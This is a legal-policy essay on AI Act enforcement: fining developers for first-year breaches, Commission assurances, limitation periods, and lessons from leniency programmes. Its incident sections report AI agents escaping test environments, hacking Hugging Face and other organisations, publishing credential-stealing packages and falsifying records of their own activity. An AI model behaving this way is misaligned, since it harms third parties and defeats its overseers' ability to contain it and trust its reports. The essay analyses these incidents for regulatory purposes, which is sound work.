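English courts sometimes go further in holding an authority to a promise. In 1993 a health authority persuaded Pamela Coughlan, who was severely disabled, and several other patients to move to a new facility, Mardon House, by promising that they could live there for as long as they chose. Five years later it decided to close Mardon House to save money. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal ruled that the authority had to keep its promise.

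The judges weighed the unfairness to the residents against the public interest in closing the home, rather than only checking whether the authority's decision was rational. They decided that breaking the promise would be an abuse of power, partly because the authority had made it to a few people about something very important to them, and keeping it would cost only money.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for AI could point out that they are also a small group and that the Commission can afford to forgo a fine. But a multinational's interest in avoiding a fine is hardly comparable to a disabled woman's interest in keeping her home, and the fine might help protect people who were not party to the bargain. English law also demands candour from those who rely on official advice. In *MFK Underwriting* (1990), a tax case, the High Court said that a taxpayer who wants to hold the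 authorities to an assurance must have put "all his cards face upwards on the table". By that standard, a developer could not rely on officials' reassurance if it had not told them that it skipped the hacking test.

American courts rarely hold the federal government to an official's mistaken advice. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), an Idaho farmer asked a government insurer's local agents whether it would cover wheat he was replanting on land where an earlier crop had failed. They told him it would, but the published regulations excluded such wheat. After a drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court ruled against him, five to four. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Court refused benefits to a retired Navy welder who had exceeded the earnings limit because he relied on outdated advice from the Navy.

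Both men wanted money that Congress had not authorised. The Court has been more sympathetic to people who use official advice as a defence against punishment. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), prosecutors charged a company with discharging waste into a river without a permit. For years, regulations from the agency responsible had suggested that the law covered only waste that obstructed ships. The Court held that the company must have a chance to show that the agency had misled it.

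That distinction makes sense for AI too. If an official wrongly promises a subsidy, taxpayers have to pay to honour it. Honouring a mistaken assurance that conduct will go unpunished does the public much less harm, at least where the regulator can still order the company to change what it does. It is also worse for a government to punish people for following its advice than to refuse them a benefit they were never due.

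### What the Commission told those who signed

The Commission's assurances concern the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants, and the code appeared on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties applied. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and the code creates no duties of its own, but following it gives a company a simple way to show that it complies with the Act.

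A company can therefore break the code without breaking the Act, if it meets the Act's requirements in another way. Even if the Commission says it will overlook a broken commitment under the code, it won't necessarily overlook a breach of the Act.

The European Commission described its first-year approach in different words on at least three web pages. On its page of questions about the code, it wrote that if signatories do not fully carry out every commitment immediately after signing, the AI Office will not consider those commitments broken and "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act". On a page for companies thinking of signing, it wrote more guardedly that the office "will not necessarily consider them to have broken their commitments", and did not mention the Act. On a third page, about its guidelines, it omitted "necessarily" but again promised nothing about the Act.

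| Commission page | Commitments under the code | Breaches of the AI Act | When fines start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the code | will not consider them broken | will not reproach | 2 August 2026 |
| Questions about signing | will "not necessarily" consider them broken | no promise | no date in this passage |
| Questions about the guidelines | will not consider them broken | no promise | 2 August 2026 |

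All three pages say that the AI Office will consider such companies to be acting in good faith and will work with them. But the pages differ in what they promise about the Act, so a prudent company would have read more than one before relying on that promise.

Even the generous version covers only companies that adhere to the code, and excuses them only for not implementing everything at once. The page about signing gives the code's newness as the reason, and the time needed to install cybersecurity measures as an example. The wording doesn't protect a company that signed and then did nothing. It is also unclear how long "immediately after signing" lasts. A company that signed in July 2025 had almost six months to organise a hacking test before a release in January. There was no deadline for signing, so another company could sign in December and have only a few weeks. Read literally, the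 promise favours the company that signed later.

The two sides have the most to gain from disputing what "reproach" means. The Commission could say that it promised only to hold back until August 2026, since it announced in the same paragraph that it would then enforce "full compliance with all obligations" with fines. A developer would reply that such a promise meant very little. The Commission had no power to fine anyone before August 2026, so a company could reasonably think it was also promising not to punish delays from the first year later.

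That reply is fairly good but not conclusive. A promise of temporary restraint had some content, because the AI Office could have criticised a company publicly during the year or refused to help it prepare. The verb is also an odd choice for a legal guarantee, since an authority that meant to rule out fines permanently could have said so.

I expect a claim to complete immunity to fail the legal test, because the assurances were inconsistent and conditional. A narrower claim looks much stronger. Suppose a signatory told the AI Office in January that its hacking test was not ready, showed it a timetable, and ran the test in May. Under every version of the Commission's statement, that company acted in good faith. Fining it for those four months would contradict what the Commission told the industry, and a court might well agree.

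The Commission also said in the guidelines that, during enforcement, it planned to take into account that outside evaluation of models was still developing and that methods might at first be inconsistent. This would help a developer whose test turned out to be poor much more than one that ran no test.

### Those who did not sign

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta did not, and Lawfare calls it the most prominent large developer to refuse. The statements about good faith and reproach don't mention companies that didn't sign.

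Companies that have not signed the code must comply with the Act by other adequate means and tell the AI Office what those means are. The Commission expects them to explain why their measures are enough, for instance by comparing those measures with the code item by item. It also warns that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models. A company that signs only some chapters loses the benefit of signing for the rest. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it could try to rely on the Commission's assurances if it omitted a hacking test, but not if it omitted a training summary.

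Non-signatories have some support. The guidelines invited every provider that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when it would comply, and promised "particular consideration" for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. These offers of help are too vague to amount to a promise about fines, but they would make it awkward for the Commission to treat a non-signatory that had accepted the invitation as if it had concealed its difficulties.

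EU law requires equal treatment of companies in comparable situations unless there is an objective reason for the difference. The Commission has a reason to treat signatories of the code differently from Meta, since signatories tell it what they are doing and commit themselves to specific measures. Article 101 of the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine, which supports a lower fine for a signatory. But if Meta and a signatory had skipped the same test and told the AI Office the same things about it, a full fine for Meta and none for the signatory would be harder to justify, because the code would then in effect be compulsory.

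### Whether a fine can cover the first year

The argument about promises matters only if the Commission could lawfully fine developers for what they did in the first year. Suppose the developer released its model in January 2026, never tested it for hacking, and withdrew it in June when a successor was ready. Any breach would have begun and ended before the Commission had the power to fine.

The argument for allowing a fine is that the duty already existed. The Commission wrote in its guidelines that the lack of enforcement in the first year "does not put into question the applicability of the obligations". The Act was published in 2024, so every developer could read what it had to do and how large a fine might be. If no fine can ever cover the first year, a company could ignore the law until August 2026 and lose nothing, while its competitors paid for testing and documentation from the start.

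Supporters can add that the August 2026 date only determines when the Commission may act. EU courts usually apply new procedural rules to earlier events. In *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011), the Court of Justice upheld a fine that the Commission had imposed in 2006 for fixing steel prices in the 1990s. The treaty that prohibited the price-fixing had expired in 2002, so the Commission relied on a newer regulation for its power to fine. The Court accepted this because that power had to exist when the Commission used it, not when the company broke the law.

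In the steel case, the judges pointed out that the old treaty already provided for fines when the company fixed its prices. By contrast, the AI Act's provision on fines for model developers did not yet apply in January 2026. Article 113, which sets the Act's timing, applied the chapter on penalties from 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", the provision on fines for general-purpose models. No national regulator could have acted instead, because only the Commission enforces model developers' duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's overview of the Act.

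The EU's legislators therefore deliberately separated the duty from the penalty. A developer that read the whole statute in January would have learned that it had to evaluate its model and that no fine yet applied if it didn't. *Dansk Rørindustri* requires penalties to "correspond with those fixed at the time when the infringement was committed", and Article 49 of the Charter likewise rules out a heavier penalty than the one applicable at that time. The Commission would answer that the amount of the fine was fixed in 2024 and only its use was postponed. I find that hard to accept, because the starting date is as much a part of the law as the amount, and a company that is expected to know the amount should be able to rely on the date.

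The better view seems to be that the Commission can't fine a developer for a breach that had ended by August 2026. The developer can object that legislators gave the industry a year in which mistakes would not be fined, and that a fine would retroactively remove that protection. This objection is narrower than the one about unknown duties, because the developer knew, or should have known, that it had to assess the risk, and so can't plead ignorance of the rule.

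The guidelines support the same reading. From 2 August 2026, they say, the Commission will use fines against providers who are "not fully compliant on that date". A company that had withdrawn the model or run the missing test by July would not fit that description. The wording doesn't expressly rule out fines for earlier breaches, so it isn't the unconditional assurance the courts look for. But it may prove more useful to developers than the promise about reproach, because it appears in formal guidelines, is consistent with the statute, and applies whether or not a company signed the code.

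Other official statements don't settle the matter. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes a year in which providers "must comply" before the powers begin, but doesn't say whether a later fine can cover that year. Lawyers have mostly been careful too. Wilson Sonsini reminded clients in August 2026 that the duties had applied for a year without enforcement powers, and advised them to check and document which of their models were covered. It did not say whether the AI Office could fine them for that year. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, likewise contrasted duties that started in 2025 with powers that started only in 2026. No EU court has decided whether a fine can cover conduct between the two dates, or whether the Commission's statements created a legitimate expectation.

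### Breaches that continued into August

The argument about the first year would not help most developers much, because they kept their models on the market. If the January model was still available on 2 August 2026 and the developer had not tested it for hacking, the developer was still in breach when the power to fine began. A fine for the period after that date punishes conduct to which both the duty and the penalty applied. The developer also had a year's warning of the date.

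The Commission must consider how long a breach lasted when it sets a fine, but whether the months before August count remains unsettled. The Act sets no monthly rate, but if the Commission decided in December to charge €3 million per month for a breach that began in early January, the developer would owe €33 million for all eleven months, or €12 million if only the four months from 2 August counted.

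The European Court of Human Rights lets states treat a series of acts as one continuing offence only if the earlier acts were already punishable. The two sides dispute whether breaches of the AI Act were punishable in January, so calling the breach continuous doesn't settle that dispute. If the argument from Article 113 is right, the fine should be €12 million.

The earlier months can still be used as evidence. If the AI Office told the developer in a compliance dialogue in March that it expected a hacking test, the developer could not claim in September that it had never thought of running one. This matters because the Commission has to show intention or negligence. Using the March conversation to prove what the developer knew in September is different from fining it for what it did in March.

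Some duties are more clearly continuing than others. A developer has to keep its documentation up to date and its model secure for as long as it offers the model, so each day of neglect is a new failure. Notification is due within two weeks, so a company that missed the deadline in January could argue that its breach was complete by the end of the month. The Commission would say that the company still owed the notification until it sent one. This seems more sensible, since otherwise a company would be safest never notifying at all. The same reasoning applies to a serious incident in spring 2026 that a company had still not reported by August.

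The legal question about the first year therefore matters mainly for models that companies retired quickly and for failures that they fixed in time. That result has some merit, because it spares developers that used the year to catch up, as intended, and gives no lasting protection to those that had still changed nothing after August.

### How long a developer has to wait

The AI Act set no time limit for these fines. In the dyestuffs cases of 1972, the Court of Justice held that even without a time limit, legal certainty prevents the European Commission from delaying a fine indefinitely. But that gives companies no date to plan around. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026 and in force since 10 August, now sets a time limit.

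The Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. If a breach continues or recurs, the five years start when it stops. Certain steps in an investigation restart the five years, including a request for information, a request for access to the model, an invitation to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The Commission normally has to finish within ten years, however often the five-year period restarts. Time when its decision is before the Court of Justice doesn't count.

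For the developer that withdrew its model in June 2026, the period would end in June 2031. If the Commission sent it a request about the missing test in December 2026, the five years would begin again and end in December 2031. Further requests could extend the period to June 2036 at the latest, plus any time in court. If the developer had instead kept the model on the market without the test, the five years would not have begun.

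The regulation has no special rule for conduct before August 2026, but this omission is equally weak evidence for the Commission and for developers. The Commission might argue that anyone who wanted to exclude the first year could have done so in this regulation. However, a time limit only restricts a power that some other provision has to grant, and the Commission can't use a procedural regulation to extend a fine that the legislators postponed.

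Companies that sell finished products as well as models will have to track a second time limit on fines. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a draft that the Commission published in October for AI systems under its direct supervision, such as a chatbot from the same company that built the underlying model. This limit is also five years, can restart, and has a ten-year maximum. The Commission planned to adopt the draft before the end of 2026.

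For a developer that wants certainty sooner, the best option is a decision closing its case, which the Commission must issue if it has opened proceedings and finds no grounds for a fine. But the Commission may reopen the case if, for example, the company gave it incomplete or misleading information, or the risks from the model have changed significantly. Since even a formal decision addressed to a company by name is subject to these exceptions, it would be surprising if a general answer on a website protected anyone more completely.

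## Do penalties bring developers to regulators or keep them away?

The European Commission can fine developers only for breaches it knows about, and it often relies on developers to report them. Supporters of forbearance expect a fine for past conduct to discourage other companies from coming forward, while supporters of early penalties expect companies to stay quiet unless they have something to fear. Researchers have tested similar predictions on polluters and price-fixing cartels, and efforts to get people to admit mistakes in aviation and medicine go back decades.

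### Polluters that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995. Under the policy, the EPA reduces or waives civil penalties for violations that a company finds through its own documented audit, discloses, and corrects within 60 days (Stafford, *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*).

In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) compiled data on the programme to study how enforcement affects the decision to report. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement measures against them. They were also more likely to do so if the agency had promised immunity for what they disclosed.

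Inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect problems, though, and those facilities have more to disclose, so the inspections may not explain all of the extra reports. Still, a recent visit plausibly reminds managers that the EPA might find a violation before they report it.

Earlier, however, criminologists had found no evidence that inspections or enforcement made companies more likely to disclose violations. They compared 551 companies that used the policy in fiscal years 1999 and 2000 with 551 that the EPA had caught breaking environmental law. But the EPA usually has to look at a company to catch it. If the companies it caught had also been inspected often, the comparison would have hidden much of the effect of inspections.

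The criminologists also found that companies used the policy more for breaches of reporting requirements than for more serious ones, such as illegal emissions. An AI regulator that offered leniency might likewise receive far more reports of late paperwork than of dangerous incidents.

A report is also worth more if the company then behaves better. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that regulators took a self-report as a sign that a company was policing itself well, and moved their enforcement elsewhere. An earlier version of the paper found that, on average, facilities that had committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence for this was strong for facilities with clean records, but there was none for those with worse records.

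According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short advises regulators that watching companies works better than warning them. She based this on hundreds of industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Enforcement may therefore help produce reports, but explicit threats seem to have less effect on how companies behave afterwards. The AI Office might benefit more from staff who can check developers' claims than from a larger maximum fine.

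The EPA never stopped inspecting, so these studies can't show whether companies would have reported themselves if leniency had been the only incentive.

### Cartels that confess

Since 1978, American prosecutors have offered leniency to companies that confess to price-fixing. At first they kept wide discretion over who received it, and few companies came forward. In August 1993 the Justice Department made leniency automatic for the first company to confess before an investigation began, and extended it to employees who cooperated. Everyone else in the cartel still risked criminal fines, and executives risked prison.

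It is hard to test whether the leniency change worked because nobody can count the cartels that prosecutors never find. Miller (2009) addressed this problem in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* with a model of how cartels form and collapse. If leniency helps prosecutors find cartels, discoveries should rise soon after the change. If it also discourages companies from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because fewer cartels remain to be found. Miller applied the model to every relevant federal charge from 1985 to 2005, and the pattern was consistent with both better detection and better deterrence.

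The evidence is indirect and comes from one change in one country. Prosecutors may also have started to look harder for cartels around 1993, for instance, which could have produced some of the same pattern. Research on the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme found no evidence that it made collusion more difficult, although the data ended in 2003, soon after an important revision to the programme.

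The American case is useful because companies could get leniency both before and after 1993. The main change was that they could now predict whether they would receive it. Miller's result therefore supports combining a precise promise of leniency with a severe threat, but it is little evidence of what leniency achieves without such a threat. The Commission's statements to AI developers differed from one web page to the next, so they were closer to the American policy before 1993.

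Each member of a cartel has to worry that another will confess first. An AI incident usually involves only one developer, so there is no accomplice to report it first. But the people harmed, outside security researchers or the developer's own staff may reveal what happened, and a developer that expects this has a similar reason to report it quickly.

### Pilots and hospitals

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took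 over collecting the reports in 1976.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports. The FAA may not use them to punish anyone, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. A pilot who files a report within ten days of a violation can also avoid a fine or suspension for it, if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA hasn't found that pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that the violation took place.

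Aviation workers have filed more than two million reports, but that number doesn't prove that the protection caused them, because nobody ran a comparable system without it at the same time. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports also can't show how often mistakes occur. The leniency works alongside enforcement. Pilots value the waiver because the FAA does suspend licences, and because controllers and radar records can reveal a mistake the pilot didn't report.

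The AI Office both receives incident reports and investigates developers. Pilots distrusted the same arrangement in aviation, which suggests that who receives a report may matter as much as the size of the penalty.

Hospitals feared that admitting an error would invite a lawsuit. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to tell patients about errors, apologise and offer compensation when its care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared 1,131 malpractice claims from before and after the change, spanning 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 a month for every 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75.

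Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan for part of that time, and the researchers had no comparison hospital, so they could not say disclosure caused the decline. Bruce Lambert and colleagues (2016) studied a similar programme at the University of Illinois's hospital system. After it began, staff filed nearly twice as many internal incident reports, and the number of claims halved. This study was also a before-and-after comparison in a single system.

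Patients kept the right to sue in both places, and the hospitals still paid for their mistakes. The studies therefore show that honesty may cost an organisation less than its lawyers expect, which is encouraging for an AI developer deciding whether to report. But they provide little evidence about public fines. A company may also be less forgiving after an AI agent attacks its servers than a patient who receives an apology.

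### What developers reported in 2026

Developers began making similar decisions about AI incidents in 2026. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office. It had not reported to the office a May incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code, with hundreds of software packages. Some of these tried to steal users' credentials, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch.

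Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems incident in September. A week later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said a Commission spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI had not reported it. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also had not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. LawAI adds that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

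Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, says that Anthropic found these cases, the earliest from April, by reviewing 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. If so, OpenAI's openness led Anthropic to look for problems it had missed for months.

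These events don't prove either side of the argument over penalties right. They all took place before the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August. OpenAI didn't need an immediate threat of a fine to make its report about Hugging Face, although it knew that the power was coming. But it did not report RubyGems under the same lenient regime, so leniency was not enough to make it report everything.

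The difference must be partly due to the incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was more serious, and the victim was a well-known company that could speak publicly about it. OpenAI may not have understood in May what its agents had done, or it may have understood and decided the law didn't require a report. The public record doesn't show which is true, though OpenAI's internal records could help to settle it.

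Known cases are also a poor guide to how many incidents go unreported, because an unreported incident is known only if somebody else finds it. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the Commission's independent scientific advisers were concerned that many incidents might go unreported. A handful of incidents at two companies can show that a developer will sometimes report without an immediate threat and that a legal duty doesn't guarantee a report, but not how a fine would change the number of reports.

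### What makes an incident "serious"

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It defines an incident as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
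- serious harm to property or the environment

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and later reused it, unchanged, when they added duties for the underlying models. It fits poorly when a model hacks another company. LawAI concludes that only harm to property plausibly applies to the Hugging Face incident, and that "property" seems to mean physical objects. Nobody reported physical damage, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report its most serious known incident.

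The Commission reads the duty more broadly. Under its guidelines, serious incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model or its physical infrastructure, such as cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The code of practice that OpenAI signed also requires a report if a model's involvement led directly or indirectly to such a breach. Neither text binds a court, but LawAI finds the broad reading compelling because the reports are meant to alert the regulator to dangers it can't see.

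That is a good argument for asking developers to report, but a weaker one for fining those that didn't. European human rights law does not let a regulator extend a punishable offence by analogy, even for a sensible purpose. The Commission's best answer is that it published its interpretation in July 2025, before the duty applied, so the developers it supervises knew what it expected. A company that signed the code would find it especially hard to claim it thought only physical damage counted.

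OpenAI could still dispute whether the RubyGems incident was serious enough, because neither text defines the threshold. According to LawAI, the Hugging Face attack was serious because the models got round controls meant to isolate them from the internet, about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and some falsified the records of their own activity. If OpenAI's account of RubyGems is correct, it had a fairly good reason to think that incident fell below the threshold. If the researchers are right about the attempts to exploit security flaws, OpenAI's silence is much harder to defend.

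### Escapes during testing

Another dispute is whether the Act covers these incidents at all. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service.

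A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus leaking from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission's position some support. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an accidental escape fits that definition poorly.

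It may be hard to establish whether a model was on the market. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, "not intended for public release". But agents running its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. OpenAI released Sol on 9 July, after the incident began but before the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement probably brought the incident within the Act and that, if so, OpenAI's report had to include every model that played a significant role.

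The official's position justifies penalties for failing to report an incident better than penalties for poor containment. Once a model has attacked a European company, its developer knows that the incident affected the EU and can report it. Before the escape, the developer could reasonably have believed that the Act didn't cover its testing precautions, and the escape doesn't change what it knew when it chose them. A fine for those precautions would therefore be more open to the objection that the developer lacked fair notice. That objection would be weaker if the model being tested was already on sale in the EU, since its developer then had duties to assess and reduce its risks.

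### From questions to possible investigations

The Commission's first public response was mild. On 31 July senior officials said AI developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026) reported. According to Mätzler, the AI Office titled its first formal requests, on 24 August, "Simple request for information".

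In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, says the office asked developers how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access outside evaluators get, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some developers did not receive these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In a separate inquiry, the office asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

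The AI Office turned to the summer's incidents in the autumn. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported on 12 October that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews reporting summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient. In late November Uuk wrote that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information, though it isn't clear whether this was a new round of questions.

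On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission said it had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It had not announced an investigation by 6 December.

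So far this looks like the gradual escalation that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended, from conversation to formal questions and perhaps to an investigation. Both companies had volunteered documents and still received formal questions. For a frontier developer, a request is a small burden compared with a fine, and the office had to check whether the voluntary documents were complete. But a smaller company might see that cooperation had brought more work and attention.

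The timing matters because developers are still learning what kind of regulator the AI Office will be. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for active enforcement, told Soares in July that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". The six months end in early February, so an investigation opened in December or January would still fall within that period.

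### What other developers would learn from the first penalty

Suppose the Commission fined OpenAI for the Hugging Face incident and did nothing about RubyGems. Another developer's lawyers would notice that OpenAI was fined only for the incident it had reported. They wouldn't necessarily conclude that reporting led to the fine, since the attack on Hugging Face did more harm and would probably have become public anyway. They would still advise their client to report an incident of that size.

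Their advice might change for a small incident that no outsider has noticed, because RubyGems would then be the closer precedent, and it would suggest that staying silent carries little risk. The AI Office most needs reports of these incidents, because nobody else will tell it about them. A fine for Hugging Face alone could therefore discourage reports of early warning signs without affecting reports of major attacks.

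Fining OpenAI for its silence about RubyGems would correct that impression, but it would penalise the company under an unclear definition. Other companies might then report every minor malfunction, which could overwhelm a small evaluation team. A fine would be easier to defend if it covered only a continued failure to report after 2 August, and easier still if it started after early September, when, according to Euractiv, the Commission publicly urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. By then OpenAI had much clearer notice than it had in May, although the warning didn't settle whether RubyGems was serious enough to report.

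The Commission could also declare that incidents like RubyGems are reportable and waive the penalty for this one. Developers could then no longer claim that the threshold was unclear, just as companies lost that excuse after the court cancelled General Electric's fine. But OpenAI would pay nothing for staying silent about an incident that independent researchers had to expose.

If Anthropic did find its incidents by searching old test records, fining it as much as a company that never looked would discourage other developers from searching, and they can't report incidents they haven't found. The EPA reduces penalties for violations that a company finds through its own audit. A similar reduction for AI developers would encourage them to check old tests, though the AI Office would need to confirm that the search was thorough and that the company hadn't left out the worst results.

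A European waiver would not protect companies from consequences of reporting that the Commission can't control. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both companies over the safety incidents (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. According to the economics of self-reporting, outside consequences like these should discourage companies from coming forward.

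The AI Act also lets EU authorities share confidential information with regulators in other countries, under certain conditions. LawAI sees this as a benefit because American officials could learn about incidents that their own laws don't require companies to report. But it may also give companies another reason to disclose less. An agreement not to use shared reports as evidence would reduce this problem, but it would also make the reports less useful to the authority receiving them.

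### Protecting companies that report

The code of practice already says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a report doesn't lead to a fine by itself. But the Commission can still investigate the conduct it describes. This protection would do little to reassure a company in the position of Coinbase, whose own questionnaire the regulator cited as evidence against it.

LawAI suggests going further with a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which would protect companies from sanctions when they report an incident. It also proposes a weaker version, in which the AI Office would issue guidance saying that it considers providers that report all their incidents to be acting in good faith and will focus on monitoring them instead of sanctioning them.

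If protection depended on reporting all incidents, each report would give a company a reason to make the next one. OpenAI, for example, would have risked its protection over the Hugging Face incident by not reporting the RubyGems one. But the office would first have to define what counts as an incident. Otherwise a company could lose its protection by misjudging the same unclear threshold that the policy was supposed to make less dangerous.

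American pilots don't get the waiver for deliberate violations, for accidents, or if the FAA has recently found them in violation. The same rule for AI would protect a developer that reported a near miss, such as a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed, but probably not a developer whose models had broken into another company. This distinction seems sensible, since regulators can learn a lot from near misses, which have no victims and rarely come to light without the developer's help.

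For successful attacks, a complete safe harbour would be harder to justify than a reduced fine, because it would let a developer skimp on containment, report whatever escaped and avoid a penalty. Experience with American cartel enforcement suggests that the AI Office should state the reduction in advance and leave itself little discretion to withhold it.

### California's narrower duty

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. LawAI argues that the definition is too narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category covers only harm on the scale that the law calls catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls counts only if the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

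The agents that falsified their records during the Hugging Face attack might fit the last category. But OpenAI would have had to judge whether their behaviour increased the risk of a catastrophe, and a company that decided there was no increase could stay silent without obviously breaking the law. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It isn't clear from public information whether the internal model behind most of the attack was trained with that many.

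Executive order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend changes, including a broader definition that covers incidents like this one. LawAI recommends that developers report certain observable events whether or not they cause harm. These include a model bypassing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack, unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, and damage to critical infrastructure. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training, so reporting would no longer depend on a computing threshold or on whether the model was on the market.

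These changes would make it fairer to penalise developers for failing to report. A developer can disagree with a regulator over whether risk has "materially increased", but it would have trouble denying that its model attacked another company's servers. The recommendations would also let the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, without waiting for legislators. Developers would then have notice of each new category before they could face a penalty for ignoring it.

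The proposal for near misses is less precise. Developers would have to report these, along with any other incident they consider important to public safety, public health or national security. Because the duty depends on the developer's own opinion, a developer couldn't easily complain that the rule was unclear. But the state would have to prove what the developer believed, and staff might learn not to write their worries down.

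LawAI's proposal would address part of this problem by requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents and to keep the evidence for five years. State officials could also demand records and testimony, and work with outside experts to examine the systems involved. SB 53 currently requires large developers to submit summaries only of the assessments of internal risks they choose to conduct, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

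## Which sanction fits conduct that was unclear at the time

Besides fining the developer for its January release or dropping the matter, a regulator can explain the rule to the whole industry, order the developer to run the missing test, declare the release unlawful without imposing a fine, or take the model off the market. The choice matters most when the law was unclear, because the fair-notice objection is strong against some of these measures and barely applies to others.

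### From guidance to deletion

The measures below run roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Measure | Past conduct | Future conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Leaves it alone | Tells every developer how the regulator reads the rule |
| Binding commitments | Usually closes the case without deciding whether there was a breach | Hold one developer to what it offered |
| Corrective order | Imposes no punishment, but may require the developer to undo lasting effects | Holds one developer to what the regulator demands |
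| Finding of breach without a fine | Declares it unlawful | Removes the excuse that nobody had ruled on the question |
| Reduced fine | Punishes it in part | Deters, and can reward care or cooperation |
| Full fine | Punishes it | Deters more strongly |
| Deletion of a model or data | Takes away what the developer gained | Ends all further use |

Guidance reaches all the developer's competitors at once, but it isn't binding. Commitments and orders bind a single company, and unless the regulator publishes its reasons, other companies learn only that one company had a problem.

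Regulators have reduced fines because the law was unclear. The organisers of the 1998 football World Cup sold many tickets in a way that favoured people with an address in France. In 1999, the European Commission held that this broke competition law but fined the organisers a symbolic €1,000, partly because earlier tournaments had used similar arrangements and previous cases offered little guidance.

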